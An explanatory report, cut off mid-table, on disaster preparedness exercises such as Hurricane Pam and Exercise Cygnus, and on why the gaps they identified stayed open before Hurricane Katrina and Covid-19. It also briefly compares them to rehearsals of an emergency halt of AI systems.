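# Pandemic and hurricane exercises whose warnings went unheeded before real disasters

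## What is a preparedness exercise, and what should happen after it?

A preparedness exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency. Governments, hospitals and companies run exercises to test their plans, train their staff and sometimes write a plan that they do not yet have. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster response in the United States, publishes the standard American method as a handbook, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). After an exercise, somebody should write down what went wrong, and the organisation should fix it before a real emergency.

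Four exercises held between 2004 and 2019 resembled disasters that followed. In July 2004, Louisiana officials worked through a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 (Exercise Cygnus), and American officials rehearsed another in August 2019 (Crimson Contagion). In October 2019, a research centre at Johns Hopkins University simulated a coronavirus pandemic (Event 201), about ten weeks before China reported the first cluster of Covid-19 cases. The organisers had chosen the right kind of disaster, and they or the participants had described gaps in preparedness that remained when it came. The puzzle is why such gaps remain after officials have written them down.

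The same problem applies to rehearsals of an AI halt, a deliberate emergency stop of AI systems across an organisation, a sector or a country. Such a rehearsal will produce a list of gaps, but the list will be of little use unless somebody closes those gaps before the real emergency.

### Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario together. According to FEMA's training page *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario may stay fixed while the group works through a list of problems, or a facilitator may keep changing it with written messages, mock telephone calls or video. Tabletops are good at exposing confusion, such as two agencies each expecting the other to run the shelters, or a plan that relies on an office that closed years ago. But because participants only describe what they would do, a tabletop doesn't test whether they could do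 it. A participant can announce that buses will leave at noon without anyone finding out whether there are drivers.

In a functional exercise, staff do their actual coordinating jobs in real time in response to a simulated event. Controllers give them news from a timed script, and evaluators compare their actions with the plan's requirements. Organisers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment, so they can learn whether a headquarters can handle the flow of reports and decisions, but they learn much less about whether the necessary trucks exist or would get through.

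Exercise Cygnus was of this kind, though the British term is "command post exercise". Participants stayed at their usual workplaces where possible and dealt with one another by email, telephone and meetings over three days, according to *Annex B* (2020), Public Health England's published report on Cygnus. The agency, which ran the exercise, acknowledged that there was no rolling news coverage and that players acted on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would behave. One participant pointed out that the agency's emergency managers could cover the local coordinating groups only because some areas were not taking part. In a real pandemic, every area would have wanted them at once.

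Full-scale exercises send people and equipment to the scene. They cost the most and come closest to a real disaster. They can test a short event, such as the evacuation of a hospital ward, but cannot reproduce months of a pandemic. None of the four exercises was full-scale, which limited what they could establish about surge capacity, the ability of a service to handle far more demand than usual at short notice. Organisers could compare estimated demand with known supply and ask managers what they would do, but could not observe what happened as beds ran out.

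FEMA advises organisations to run a series of increasingly complex exercises that share the same priorities. Crimson Contagion followed that pattern. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists an internal federal tabletop in January 2019, a tabletop for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and the functional exercise in August.

### Testing a plan, writing one, persuading leaders

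Organisers also run exercises for different purposes, and people can easily blame an exercise for not doing something it was never designed to do.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion mainly tested existing arrangements. Such a test needs a standard, which in HSEEP is a "capability target" set beforehand. The target specifies an action, a quantity and a time limit, such as containing chemical leaks at a given number of sites within a given number of hours. Staff also need to know the plan being tested. Otherwise, when they struggle, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the plan is bad or just new to them. In Cygnus, some of the plans were drafts or only months old, and staff had not trained on them. Public Health England asked readers to bear that in mind.

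Hurricane Pam was an exercise for writing a plan. Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran it under contract to FEMA, told a Senate committee in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the usual order is to write a plan (6 to 18 months), train people on it (6 to 12 months) and then exercise it (18 to 24 months), which takes two and a half to four and a half years in total. Louisiana did not want to wait that long, so IEM held the first workshop 53 days after winning the contract and brought planners and operational staff together to write the plan around one detailed storm. FEMA's closing press release, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), also gave the aim as developing joint response plans.

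Because it was written so quickly, IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004) was still a draft. It is dated 6 August, two weeks after the workshop, and carries a warning not to read it as official policy. A plan that comes out of an exercise is itself untested. Nobody had trained on this one or tested it when Katrina struck, and Beriwal (2005), in *Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina*, called it version 1.0 of something that needed to be version 10.0.

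Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted Event 201 to persuade policymakers and business leaders that a severe pandemic could disrupt a country as badly as a national security crisis. "Our exercises are primarily educational tools," he told Contagion in *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. The Center's own page, *Event 201*, describes the exercise as illustrating where governments and companies would have to work together. The exercise took one morning, from 8.45 to 12.30 according to the schedule of the World Economic Forum (2019), a co-host, with a live broadcast for the public.

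An exercise like this is closer to a demonstration than a test, because its organisers have a fair idea of the main conclusion before they start. In *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, Pearce (2019) wrote for the Johns Hopkins news site that every fictional pandemic from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security since 2001 had taught the same lesson, "We are nowhere near prepared." The centre denied having made a prediction in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020). It had no national stockpile to fill and no emergency plan of its own to rewrite, so success would have meant that other people changed their minds and their budgets.

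| Exercise | Date | Organiser | Type | Scenario | Participants | Time until the real disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 16–23 July 2004 (first workshop) | FEMA and the State of Louisiana, with IEM | Planning workshop built on a scenario | Slow Category 3 hurricane leaves 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans | More than 300 officials | 13 months |
| Exercise Cygnus | 18–20 October 2016 | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | Command post (functional) exercise | Week seven of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the UK population | More than 950 people | 3 years 2 months |
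| Crimson Contagion | 13–16 August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Functional exercise, after two tabletops and a seminar | H7N9 bird influenza that spreads from person to person | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and others | 4½ months |
| Event 201 | 18 October 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation | Tabletop | SARS-like coronavirus spreads from pig farms in Brazil | 15 players and an online audience | About 10 weeks |

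The last column runs to 29 August 2005 for Katrina and to 31 December 2019 for Covid-19, when the Chinese authorities reported the cluster of cases in Wuhan. The participant figures are not quite comparable. HHS (2020) counted organisations, including 74 local health departments and coalition regions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos and more than 100 private partners. The figure of 15 for Event 201, from Becker's Hospital Review's *Johns Hopkins hosts pandemic simulation*, covers only the leaders at the table.

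Beriwal puts a full round of planning, training and exercising at two and a half to four and a half years. Only Cygnus took place long enough before the real disaster to leave time for one. Public Health England signed its report on Cygnus in July 2017, nine months after the exercise, which is twice as long as the gap between Crimson Contagion and Covid-19. Slow follow-up therefore cannot fully explain what went wrong after Crimson Contagion and Event 201.

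### From a finding to a fix

HSEEP treats an exercise as one pass through a five-part cycle: program management, design and development, conduct, evaluation, and improvement planning. Senior leaders set multi-year priorities. Planners turn these into objectives and a scenario, and players respond to the scenario during the exercise. Evaluators compare what happened with what should have happened under the plan and trace the differences to their root causes. They then draft an after-action report, which describes the exercise and gives findings and recommendations. At an after-action meeting, the participating organisations agree on corrective actions, which are specific changes, each with an owner and a deadline. They track every action until it is complete and check that it worked, and the results inform the next set of priorities.

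Congress wrote the national exercise programme into law in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The system is still in use. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA proposed to keep its standard forms for after-action reports and improvement plans, which some of its grants require, and expected 471 responses a year, taking about 14,500 hours in total. The 2020 HSEEP handbook came out after all four exercises, and Cygnus was British, so this report uses HSEEP as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim that anyone broke its rules.

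After an exercise, a finding has to become a recommendation with an owner and money, and the work has to be completed and retested. Suppose an exercise shows that a region's hospitals would run out of ventilators in the fifth week of a pandemic. Somebody has to turn that finding into a recommendation, perhaps to buy 500 machines or to arrange a loan from neighbouring regions. One office has to be accountable for the recommendation, and it needs money to stock the ventilators and provide nurses who can run them. A later exercise then has to check that the machines arrive and work.

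If any step between the finding and the stocked storeroom is missed, patients in the fifth week are no better off than if nobody had held the exercise. For example, someone assigned to act on a finding can't buy ventilators without a budget. If only the retest is missed, the gap may have closed, but no one will know whether it has.

Four steps lie between a finding and completed work. If, for illustration, each has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, all four succeed about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), leaving about a third of the gaps open. At 80% per step, the figure drops to 41%. Real steps are not independent, which can make things worse. The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2025) warns that without senior support it is hard to get the authority, resources or traction for improvements. One uninterested minister can therefore cause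 several steps to fail. According to The New York Times' *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, planning after Crimson Contagion took place many layers down in the bureaucracy, and the urgency apparently never reached the top of the executive branch or Congress.

An exercise report may not make anyone responsible for acting on its lessons. In the Cygnus report, Public Health England suggested that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons and assess whether any further action was appropriate. The suggestion didn't name those organisations or set a deadline. The Northern Irish evaluation of the same exercise, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, did include a promise of an action plan once the report was out.

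HSEEP is much stricter about owners and deadlines, but it has weaknesses too. FEMA tells evaluators to ask what resources an improvement needs and how to obtain them, but does not list a budget among the outcomes of the after-action meeting. It also tells organisations to complete improvements at the lowest level possible, which makes sense for fixing a confused telephone list but does not help with a national shortage of masks. In FEMA's example of a good corrective action, the fictional Central City holds a seminar to clarify who does what in a chemical accident. The example sets deadlines only for planning the seminar and identifying whom to invite, so the city could meet both while its firefighters remained as confused as before.

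Emergency planners distinguish between a lesson identified, which somebody has written down, and a lesson learned, which has changed practice or capacity. Under the UK government's voluntary guidance, a lesson is learned only when an organisation has finished a planned programme of work on the problem and evaluated it as successful. The Greater London Authority, in advice to cities on terrorism, asks for "a demonstrated change in behaviour". By either test, a government can accept a recommendation without yet having learned the lesson. *Annex A*, a note the UK government published alongside the Cygnus report, states that officials accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". That wording could mean that the work was complete or that it had only begun.

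In *COVID-19*, a column comparing Pam with Crimson Contagion, Eric Holdeman writes that "lessons learned" almost always end up as "lessons observed", because no one acts on the findings. Holdeman used to head emergency management for King County in Washington State, and this is his impression as a practitioner, not a count. Still, the distinction between lessons learned and lessons observed is useful in the four cases.

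An organisation can lose a lesson it has already learned. The UK guidance adds a further stage, embedding, for changes that last through staff turnover and hold up in later exercises and real emergencies. Without embedding, lessons can depend on staff memory. In Cygnus, for example, Public Health England found that seven years after Britain's 2009 influenza pandemic, local organisations were relying on what their staff remembered of it and were already losing that memory.

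## What did Hurricane Pam predict, and what was ready when Katrina came?

Louisiana spent nearly five years trying to get the exercise that became Hurricane Pam. Emergency planners already knew that floodwater entering New Orleans would be trapped, because much of the city lies below sea level inside a ring of levees. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the report on Katrina by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006), traced the project back to Hurricane Georges, which headed for Louisiana in late September 1998 and veered away at the last moment.

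### Five years of asking

In the autumn of 1999, Colonel Michael Brown of Louisiana's emergency office (no relation to the Michael Brown who ran FEMA during Katrina) brought together FEMA's regional staff, the Army Corps of Engineers and parish (county) officials. They asked what Hurricane Georges would have done if it had not turned north, and soon concluded that a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane (on a scale of 1 to 5) could cause a catastrophe. On 14 August 2000, Brown asked FEMA to fund a plan for rescue, evacuation, shelter and repairs, but FEMA did not respond at the time.

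FEMA's next director, Joe Allbaugh, visited New Orleans in spring 2001 and was surprised to find no federal plan for such a storm. State and regional officials wrote him a proposal that August. They expected a major hurricane to trap 300,000 to 500,000 people in flooded areas, and they wanted a contractor to find pick-up points and vehicles for residents without cars. In October, FEMA paid URS Corporation $97,000 to gather information.

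The work then stopped and started for a year. Sean Fontenot, formerly Louisiana's chief emergency planner, told the same Senate hearing as Beriwal that FEMA headquarters announced in January 2002 that it had no more money for the project. FEMA had also moved staff to homeland security work, and it disagreed with the state about what the project should cover. An attempt to restart after Hurricane Lili in late 2002 failed. URS still mapped the likely flooding, and in its paper on shelter it assumed that draining the city could take up to a year. In May 2002, FEMA's regional office published a study showing that about 100,000 people in greater New Orleans had no transport of their own, so the problem that did so much harm in Katrina was known before the Pam exercise.

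In November 2003, officials briefed General John Gordon, a White House adviser. According to Fontenot, Gordon was astonished that no plan existed and promised to help find money. FEMA called in March 2004 to say it had funds, but Louisiana had to spend them by 30 September.

### Building the storm

The exercise had to take place by the end of July because August and September are the worst months for hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico. That left planners no time to write a plan and then test it. Fontenot objected when he first heard that the exercise would come before the plan. He changed his mind because the people who would run the response were going to write the plan. He told the senators that too many plans ignored how an operation works in practice, and that nobody could use them.

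The National Weather Service supplied Pam's track, and IEM calculated the consequences parish by parish. To estimate deaths, IEM first had to estimate how many people would leave. It started from research on earlier storms and from opinion surveys, then asked emergency managers in each of the 13 parishes whether the figure looked credible under their existing plans. The organisers feared that participants would spend the week disputing the numbers if local officials had not checked them. IEM estimated that 36% of 1.9 million residents and tourists would leave before landfall.

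Pam's predicted death toll was 67,000 according to the Senate committee and 61,290 according to Beriwal. Both figures are far above the 1,330 deaths that the White House counted in *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Pam also predicted that 200,000 to 300,000 people would need evacuation after landfall. Hospitals would be overcrowded, and their backup generators would fail or run out of fuel before staff could move patients elsewhere. Floodwater would cover more than 500 miles of major roads. Many police officers, firefighters and medics would be unable to work, and the state would need more shelter and transport than it had.

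The planning document that grew out of the exercise had reached 412 pages by the time the Associated Press obtained a copy in September 2005. It forecast 187,862 injuries, a more precise figure than anyone could have justified. But the detail was useful to parish officials, who received numbers for their own parish and could work out how many beds or boats they lacked.

The first workshop ran from 16 to 23 July 2004 in Baton Rouge. Six rooms were each devoted to one topic all week, such as search and rescue or temporary medical care, and three others changed topic daily. Participants in every room had to write part of the plan using an agreed template. IEM supplied a facilitator and a note-taker for each room, and a federal and a state official reported the room's progress to the exercise's joint command every day. Fontenot did not expect a finished plan and would have been content with a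 70% start.

He also told the hearing that Pam had no formal evaluation, because it had no plan to test. This made sense, but an evaluation is normally what leads to corrective actions. Some tasks did have deadlines, and parishes, for example, had until October 2005 to find vacant lots for trailer parks. But when Senator Joseph Lieberman asked Beriwal whether there was any mechanism for turning the plan into changes in government, she replied that a contractor had even less power than the state to make them. IEM had been waiting for further direction.

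### Why evacuation before the storm dropped out

Fontenot and FEMA's regional staff had proposed 14 topics, from evacuation before landfall to rebuilding. In April 2004, FEMA officials said 14 topics would be too expensive, and the state cut six, including evacuation before landfall.

Witnesses defended the choice. Beriwal said that for 20 to 25 years every hurricane exercise in southeast Louisiana had dealt only with evacuation, and Pam was meant to be the first to look at the response after the storm. Wayne Fairley, who headed response operations in FEMA's regional office, told the committee's investigators that the state felt prepared for evacuation, with routes and maps already drawn up. For people with cars, this was largely true. About a million people left before Katrina, according to *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, another chapter of the Senate report, and the worst traffic jams lasted two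 to three hours, compared with 12 to 15 hours before Hurricane Ivan in 2004.

Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, was more critical. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), she blamed the cuts for both the missing evacuation and the choice of a less severe storm. The second charge is weak, because planners had settled on a slow Category 3 hurricane in 1999, and Fontenot wanted one to show that New Orleans could flood without a Category 4 or 5. Funding does explain why evacuation was cut back, although Beriwal recalled that three of the eight days were still spent on matters before landfall.

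The cut hurt people without cars, because anyone not picked up by bus before the storm would need a boat or helicopter afterwards, and then a bus as well. The 2001 work plan had given top priority to determining the number and location of potential evacuees and reviewing existing evacuation plans. By 2004, FEMA was funding work on post-storm rescue and transport on the assumption that Louisiana had solved pre-storm evacuation. Scott Wells, a FEMA official, later testified that state officials at Pam had told him not to worry about evacuation at all.

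### The missing $15,000

IEM finished its 120-page draft on 6 August 2004, and Louisiana's emergency office promised in FEMA's closing press release to polish the action plans within 60 days. Organisers scheduled a follow-up session for September but had to postpone it because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. That was about 1% of the more than $1.5 million the agency had committed to the project by late August 2005. FEMA officials blamed "DHS taxes", the money that FEMA's new parent, the Department of Homeland Security, took from the agency's budget. The Senate committee also blamed Louisiana, which could have paid the fares itself.

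How much harm the delay did is less clear than the story suggests. Collins said at the hearing that the workshops did not resume until late July 2005 and that officials therefore produced no further planning documents before Katrina. But Beriwal's written statement records a workshop in New Orleans from 29 November to 3 December 2004, where about 100 officials worked on shelter, housing and medical care. By early January 2005, IEM had produced five versions of the planning documents.

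Transport planning suffered more. Officials did not hold a workshop on it until 25 July 2005, a year after the first session and five weeks before Katrina. Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's director of response, recalled that money had become easier to get only after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, came back from Asia preoccupied with catastrophes, and Tolbert told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami had.

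The last workshop, on medical care, ended on 24 August 2005, five days before Katrina made landfall. Officials had not yet covered security, command and control, communications, feeding or tracing missing relatives. They also had not begun the second phase, which was to combine the separate action plans and check whether anyone had the resources to carry them out. Scoop's *A letter to Homeland Security Secretary Chertoff* gives 30 September 2005 as the end of the contract period for a final plan.

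### 600 buses and 1,200 drivers

When the first workshop closed in July 2004, FEMA announced that the search and rescue group had developed a transport plan for moving stranded residents to safety. A year later, at the final briefing of the transport workshop, Don Day of the US Department of Transportation told his colleagues that they were "less than 10% done" with planning for the buses and the people. By contrast, participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies.

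They had at least written a timeline. Fifty hours before landfall, agencies would position 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to begin moving rescued people as soon as the storm passed. The numbers were rough. Day thought 600 buses would be enough only to carry people away from the collection points. Jules Hurst, a transport supervisor at FEMA, heard an estimate of 75,000 evacuees a day for ten days and suggested 5,000 buses a day.

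Nobody had clear responsibility for finding even 600 buses. The timeline listed their source as "Local/State/Federal", and listed the same source for drivers, plus volunteers. At the hearing, Fairley, Fontenot and Beriwal all said it was obvious that the city would first provide what it could, the state would then add to that, and FEMA would supply the rest on request. But *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, the Senate report's chapter on the buses, records other accounts. One federal transport official had sensed that the state and local participants were relying on the federal team to fix everything. The head of the Louisiana National Guard, who had been briefed on the workshop, testified that FEMA had accepted responsibility for the evacuation. Hurst remembered offering buses if the state or the city asked for them.

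Mark Wallace, who helped FEMA design Pam, told investigators that the governor, the mayor and FEMA's director could have reached binding agreements if they had taken part. Fairley was comfortable with the officials who did attend, since they could take decisions back to their superiors. Looking back, Beriwal thought that leaders needed to be there.

Pam's own follow-up added to the confusion at state level. After the first workshop, Fontenot had the state's emergency plan rewritten so that each federal agency would have a counterpart in Louisiana. The new version, which took effect in April 2005, made the state's Department of Transportation and Development responsible for evacuation transport. Its secretary, Johnny Bradberry, signed the plan even though he thought his department was unsuited to the job because it had no buses or drivers. The Senate committee found no evidence that he raised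 this with anyone outside the department before Katrina. Notes from the July workshop indicate that the department's emergency services chief, Joe Modicut, took part in planning for the buses, but he later said he had learned only on the weekend before landfall that his department had to provide them.

Joseph Matthews, who ran New Orleans's emergency office, told the July workshop that the city had reserved transit and school buses but lacked qualified drivers, and that it had not finished negotiating with other transport companies.

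Katrina came ashore on a Monday morning, so the 50-hour mark fell early on Saturday, 27 August. *Hurricane Pam* reports that IEM rushed a draft of the transport plan to FEMA that day. *Post-Landfall Evacuation* dates the written draft to 9 September, but the plan would have come too late to follow on either date.

The timeline may also have been unworkable for buses from far away. Officials believed these would take at least 72 hours to arrive, partly because mechanics had to change the tyres on city buses for long motorway trips. Having them in place 50 hours before landfall would have meant ordering them 122 hours ahead, on 24 August, only a day after Katrina formed near the Bahamas. Few officials would have sent hundreds of buses towards New Orleans that early. The timeline therefore depended on nearby buses, arranged well in advance.

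Over the weekend, Hurst warned the US Department of Transportation that it might need to find 1,000 to 2,000 buses. The department asked its contractor what was available but did not order any, because FEMA had not authorised it to. On Sunday morning, FEMA's acting deputy director, Patrick Rhode, emailed colleagues that they needed 72 hours and didn't have them. The committee found no sign that his email led to any action.

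On Monday, the day of landfall, Governor Kathleen Blanco asked Brown for 500 buses and he agreed. FEMA did not pass the order to the Department of Transportation until 1.45 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours later, and then asked for 455. Brown could not explain the delay. The first buses reached a staging area at LaPlace, outside the city, at about 6.30 that morning, and some 200 had joined the evacuation within a day of the order. The 72-hour estimate was too pessimistic for the nearest buses. If FEMA had placed the order as soon as Brown agreed, buses might have reached the city on Tuesday. The Guard's commander testified that his troops could have got people from the Superdome to buses on any day from Monday.

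Up to 200 of the city's transit buses also sat on high ground at the Poland Street Wharf, which stayed dry and reachable by road. The transit authority had parked them there before the storm but never told city officials, who believed the fleet was under water. No one tried to send drivers until Thursday. In the Superdome, 20,000 to 30,000 people waited after the power failed on Monday and the plumbing on Tuesday. The evacuation there got fully under way on Thursday. Another 19,000 people waited at the convention centre until Saturday.

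Fontenot told the hearing that federal rules would have prevented FEMA from handing over buses 50 hours ahead, before a disaster declaration. But the Senate committee pointed out that the National Response Plan, the federal government's guide to major emergencies, allowed agencies to offer help in a catastrophe without a request. It therefore called the failure at least partly one of leadership. Pam's participants had warned in their draft, the Associated Press reported, that saving lives might require sending resources "before they are requested" through normal channels.

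### What responders used

As Katrina approached, officials looked for the Pam documents. "The Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere," Brown told investigators. William Lokey, who led FEMA's operations in Louisiana, put IEM's planners in the federal and state operations centres, partly to remind people of what they had agreed to. Early on Sunday, the day before landfall, staff at FEMA's national coordination centre searched the plan and found federal tasks that nobody had yet addressed.

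The best-known idea to come out of the workshops was a relay for rescued people. Boat and helicopter crews would drop them at the nearest high ground, which participants called a "lily pad", and go straight back for more instead of making long trips to shelters. Other teams would take them on to a Temporary Medical Operations Staging Area, a large site where medical staff could examine people and decide who needed a hospital.

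The first leg worked, and Beriwal estimated that helicopters and boats rescued between 65,000 and more than 100,000 people. Responders opened medical staging areas at Louisiana State University and Nicholls State University, two of the three sites that Pam's participants had planned, and used the New Orleans airport as another. By Beriwal's figures, almost 100,000 people passed through two of these staging areas, more than 15,000 of them in one day.

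The relay failed between the high ground and the medical sites because there weren't enough buses. Crews left people on motorway overpasses with no food, water or onward transport, some of them for days. Medical staff drew more people to the Cloverleaf, a motorway junction that was one of the largest collection points, and supplies ran short. Scott Delacroix, a doctor working there, drove to Baton Rouge to take supplies from a stockpile in the car park of the state's emergency centre.

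The Pam scenario also included hospital patients trapped in buildings with failing generators, and officials held three workshops that dealt with medical care. But at 5.30 a.m. on the day Katrina made landfall, federal response staff wrote in an email that planners had never completed arrangements for evacuating patients left in hospitals after the storm.

Some participants applied what they had learned from Pam. Jesse St. Amant, who ran emergency preparedness in Plaquemines Parish, said at the hearing that one result of the exercise was an evacuation guide, which his parish delivered to every home about a month before Katrina. The Louisiana National Guard used lessons from Pam on distributing food and water. St. Amant called Pam a success but complained that its lessons had not reached the public officials who needed them.

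### Two verdicts on an unfinished plan

Beriwal told the senators that Pam "helped save lives and reduce suffering", even though the planning was incomplete. Tolbert told investigators that the response would have gone even worse without the exercise, because federal, state and local officials would not have thought through the consequences together.

Beriwal's evidence is uneven, and her company had built the exercise. She reported that a federal official "guessed" that responders had used almost 75% of the plan to some degree. She also suggested that Pam's enormous predicted death toll had spurred officials to get people out, though she gave most of the credit to weather forecasters and the media. Another likely cause is that Louisiana had improved its traffic plans after the jams before Hurricane Ivan, and *Pre-Storm Evacuations* credits those revisions with helping the evacuation succeed.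 The rescue relay and the medical staging areas are stronger evidence for her case, since participants had planned both in the Pam workshops and responders then used them.

The Senate committee acknowledged these successes but concluded that "too little was done to act on the plans". Its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that officials had used some of the draft concepts successfully but had ignored many of the warnings or dealt with them inadequately. The House Select Committee also said that Pam's lessons were not fully implemented.

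Both verdicts can be right. Rescue crews could use the idea of a relay as soon as they understood it, because they already had boats and helicopters. An evacuation by bus needed contracts, drivers and an agency that accepted the job, and a draft plan supplied none of these. Nobody can say how many lives the exercise saved, because the death toll without it is unknowable. But the committee's case on the buses does not depend on that number. A month before the storm, officials had written down how many buses they needed, and no level of government arranged for them to be there.

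## What did Exercise Cygnus find, and what became of its 22 lessons?

Exercise Cygnus had more follow-up than Hurricane Pam, which had no formal evaluation and nobody responsible for turning its plan into changes in government. The participating organisations submitted evaluations of Cygnus, senior ministers discussed pandemic influenza four months after the exercise, and officials set up a board to carry out the work. But in June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete.

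### Week seven of "swan flu"

Officials had planned to hold the exercise two years earlier. Planning slides from the Lincolnshire Local Resilience Forum (2020) show a meeting of health officials scheduled for 14 May 2014 and three days of simulation for the week of 13 October. The May meeting took place, and Wales ran its own part of the exercise that year, but organisers postponed the rest because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. They resumed planning in December 2015 and kept the original scenario.

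In August 2016, at the request of the chief medical officer, Public Health England ran a one-day tabletop exercise called Exercise Cygnet to prepare the health services. All the organisations had plans for both a moderate and a severe pandemic, but the plans lacked detail on how to carry them out. Participants drew up a long list of matters to settle before October.

The main exercise began on 18 October 2016 and was set in the seventh week of a fictional "swan flu" pandemic. The government had ordered a vaccine, but none had arrived. New scientific estimates suggested that the outbreak would come close to the government's worst case, in which half the population falls ill. Public Health England's report gives the likely toll as 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). Its section on handling bodies uses a higher figure of about 450,000, which assumes that 1.5% of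 those infected would die. Planners had reduced that rate from 2.5% to allow for antiviral drugs.

The three-day exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the national government's crisis centre. Two meetings were for officials and two for ministers. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, chaired the ministers on the second day, and participants received the decisions through the chain of command, as they would in a real emergency.

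The local participants came from local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services, the NHS and other public bodies that plan for emergencies in their area. During an emergency, their members run the local response through a strategic coordinating group. Only eight of the 42 forums took part, according to evidence in *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

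### What the scenario overwhelmed

Public Health England concluded that the UK's command structures were a sound basis for responding to a pandemic, but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

It grouped the reasons under four "learning outcomes":

- The UK needed a "concept of operations" for a pandemic, a single document explaining what each organisation does and how they work together. The national strategy dated from 2011, came with at least eight other documents and referred to some plans or organisations that no longer existed.
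- The government should consider changing laws and regulations that would get in the way of an emergency response.
- Officials needed to understand how the public would react to a pandemic this severe.
- Some key services could not bring in enough extra staff and resources to meet the demand.

Several of the 22 detailed lessons concerned information. The communities department struggled to combine reports from the eight local groups into one picture for COBR. Some areas described their situation as under control and others as close to catastrophe. Local groups complained that they were hearing too little back. They were also planning with at least three sets of figures, even though all of them came from the same data.

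On the first day, participants decided to consider "population-based triage" in hospitals. This is an emergency system for use only when there are too few staff and resources for normal care. Doctors would give scarce treatment to patients with a reasonable chance of medical success, and some patients who would normally receive it would go without. NHS England had drafted proposals, but nobody had prepared a strategy for explaining such a decision to the public.

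The official messages did not help. NHS England cancelled all planned surgery, while Public Health England kept repeating its basic advice. On the first morning, its North West branch posted a message beginning "The UK is well prepared for Swan Flu". Public Health England later showed some of the coverage to a focus group, whose members thought people might take the contradictions as evidence of a cover-up.

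The scenario also produced more bodies than local services could handle, and they asked the national government for guidance. Ministers could have expected this, because in 2010 they had allowed local responders to plan for fewer deaths than in the national assumptions. Participants found that very few people understood the procedures for managing large numbers of deaths. One said their area's plan was very good and officials reviewed it every year, but hardly anyone understood it.

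At the COBR meetings, participants repeatedly turned to the armed forces to supply medical staff, field hospitals and drivers, to stand in for absent prison officers and to help police keep order at pharmacies. Public Health England pointed out that soldiers would catch influenza too, and that the rules allow military help only when there is no reasonable alternative.

These were serious problems, but a department could carry out many of the resulting lessons by writing a paper. The Department for Education was to "study" school closures, for example, and several departments were to "review" the arrangements for excess deaths. One lesson is only an observation that communication works better when a wide range of people are involved. Some of the lessons name the departments responsible, but none specifies a quantity, a sum of money or a deadline.

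### Discharging patients into social care

The finding on social care is an example of what could happen under these arrangements. Social care in Britain means care homes and help at home for older and disabled people. Private companies provide much of it, so the government cannot simply instruct the sector to take more people.

NHS England's plan for a severe pandemic included "reverse triage", which meant identifying patients who could leave hospital to make room for others. Many of those discharged would still need care, so someone would have to find them a place in a care home or a carer who could visit. Local responders doubted that the social care system could provide this support on the scale the NHS expected.

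The Department of Health had devised a form for reporting social care capacity, but local groups could not complete it accurately because private providers held much of the information. Local groups sent the forms to the communities department and copied in the Department of Health, and it was unclear which department was responsible. Some vulnerable people also depended on relatives and friends who might fall ill. One participant feared that hundreds of people might go without help because no one would identify them.

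Staffing made the plan even less realistic. Social care was under strain even in normal times, and Public Health England warned that coping with 20% to 40% of staff absent could be very challenging. Participants had assumed that volunteers could help, but had not checked how many there would be. They paid little attention to social care at the COBR meetings, where they might have resolved the problem.

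Public Health England suggested that the government could arrange contracts with hotel chains, reopen closed facilities or buy places from the largest care home companies. It also suggested setting money aside so that councils or the NHS could pay for places quickly, and recruiting recently retired nurses and care workers. But the formal lessons were much weaker. One was that officials should develop a method for assessing capacity, and another was that they should examine "the possibility" of expanding it.

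Officials did some of this work. In an April 2017 plan, they promised measures to ensure England had enough adult social care during a severe pandemic. NHS England and the health department prepared an internal paper on social care and community health services. Public Health England updated its list of addresses for delivering personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks and gloves, to care providers.

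In a June 2020 progress table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, government officials listed surge planning for adult social care among the programme's results. However, Hallett found that surge planning for health and social care was still incomplete in January 2020, and that the government had not addressed the repeated warnings about social care. An up-to-date address list would help masks reach a care home but would not give it more beds or carers.

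### The same problems since 2003

Exercises had been exposing similar weaknesses for more than a decade. The table gives the main examples from Hallett's report.

| Exercise | Date and place | Disease | Problems similar to those in Cygnus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape | June 2003, England and Wales | SARS | Too little surge capacity in the NHS; unclear roles for government departments; no adequate strategy for care homes |
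| Goliath | December 2003, Northern Ireland | SARS | Unclear individual roles; a need to plan for a larger response from the start |
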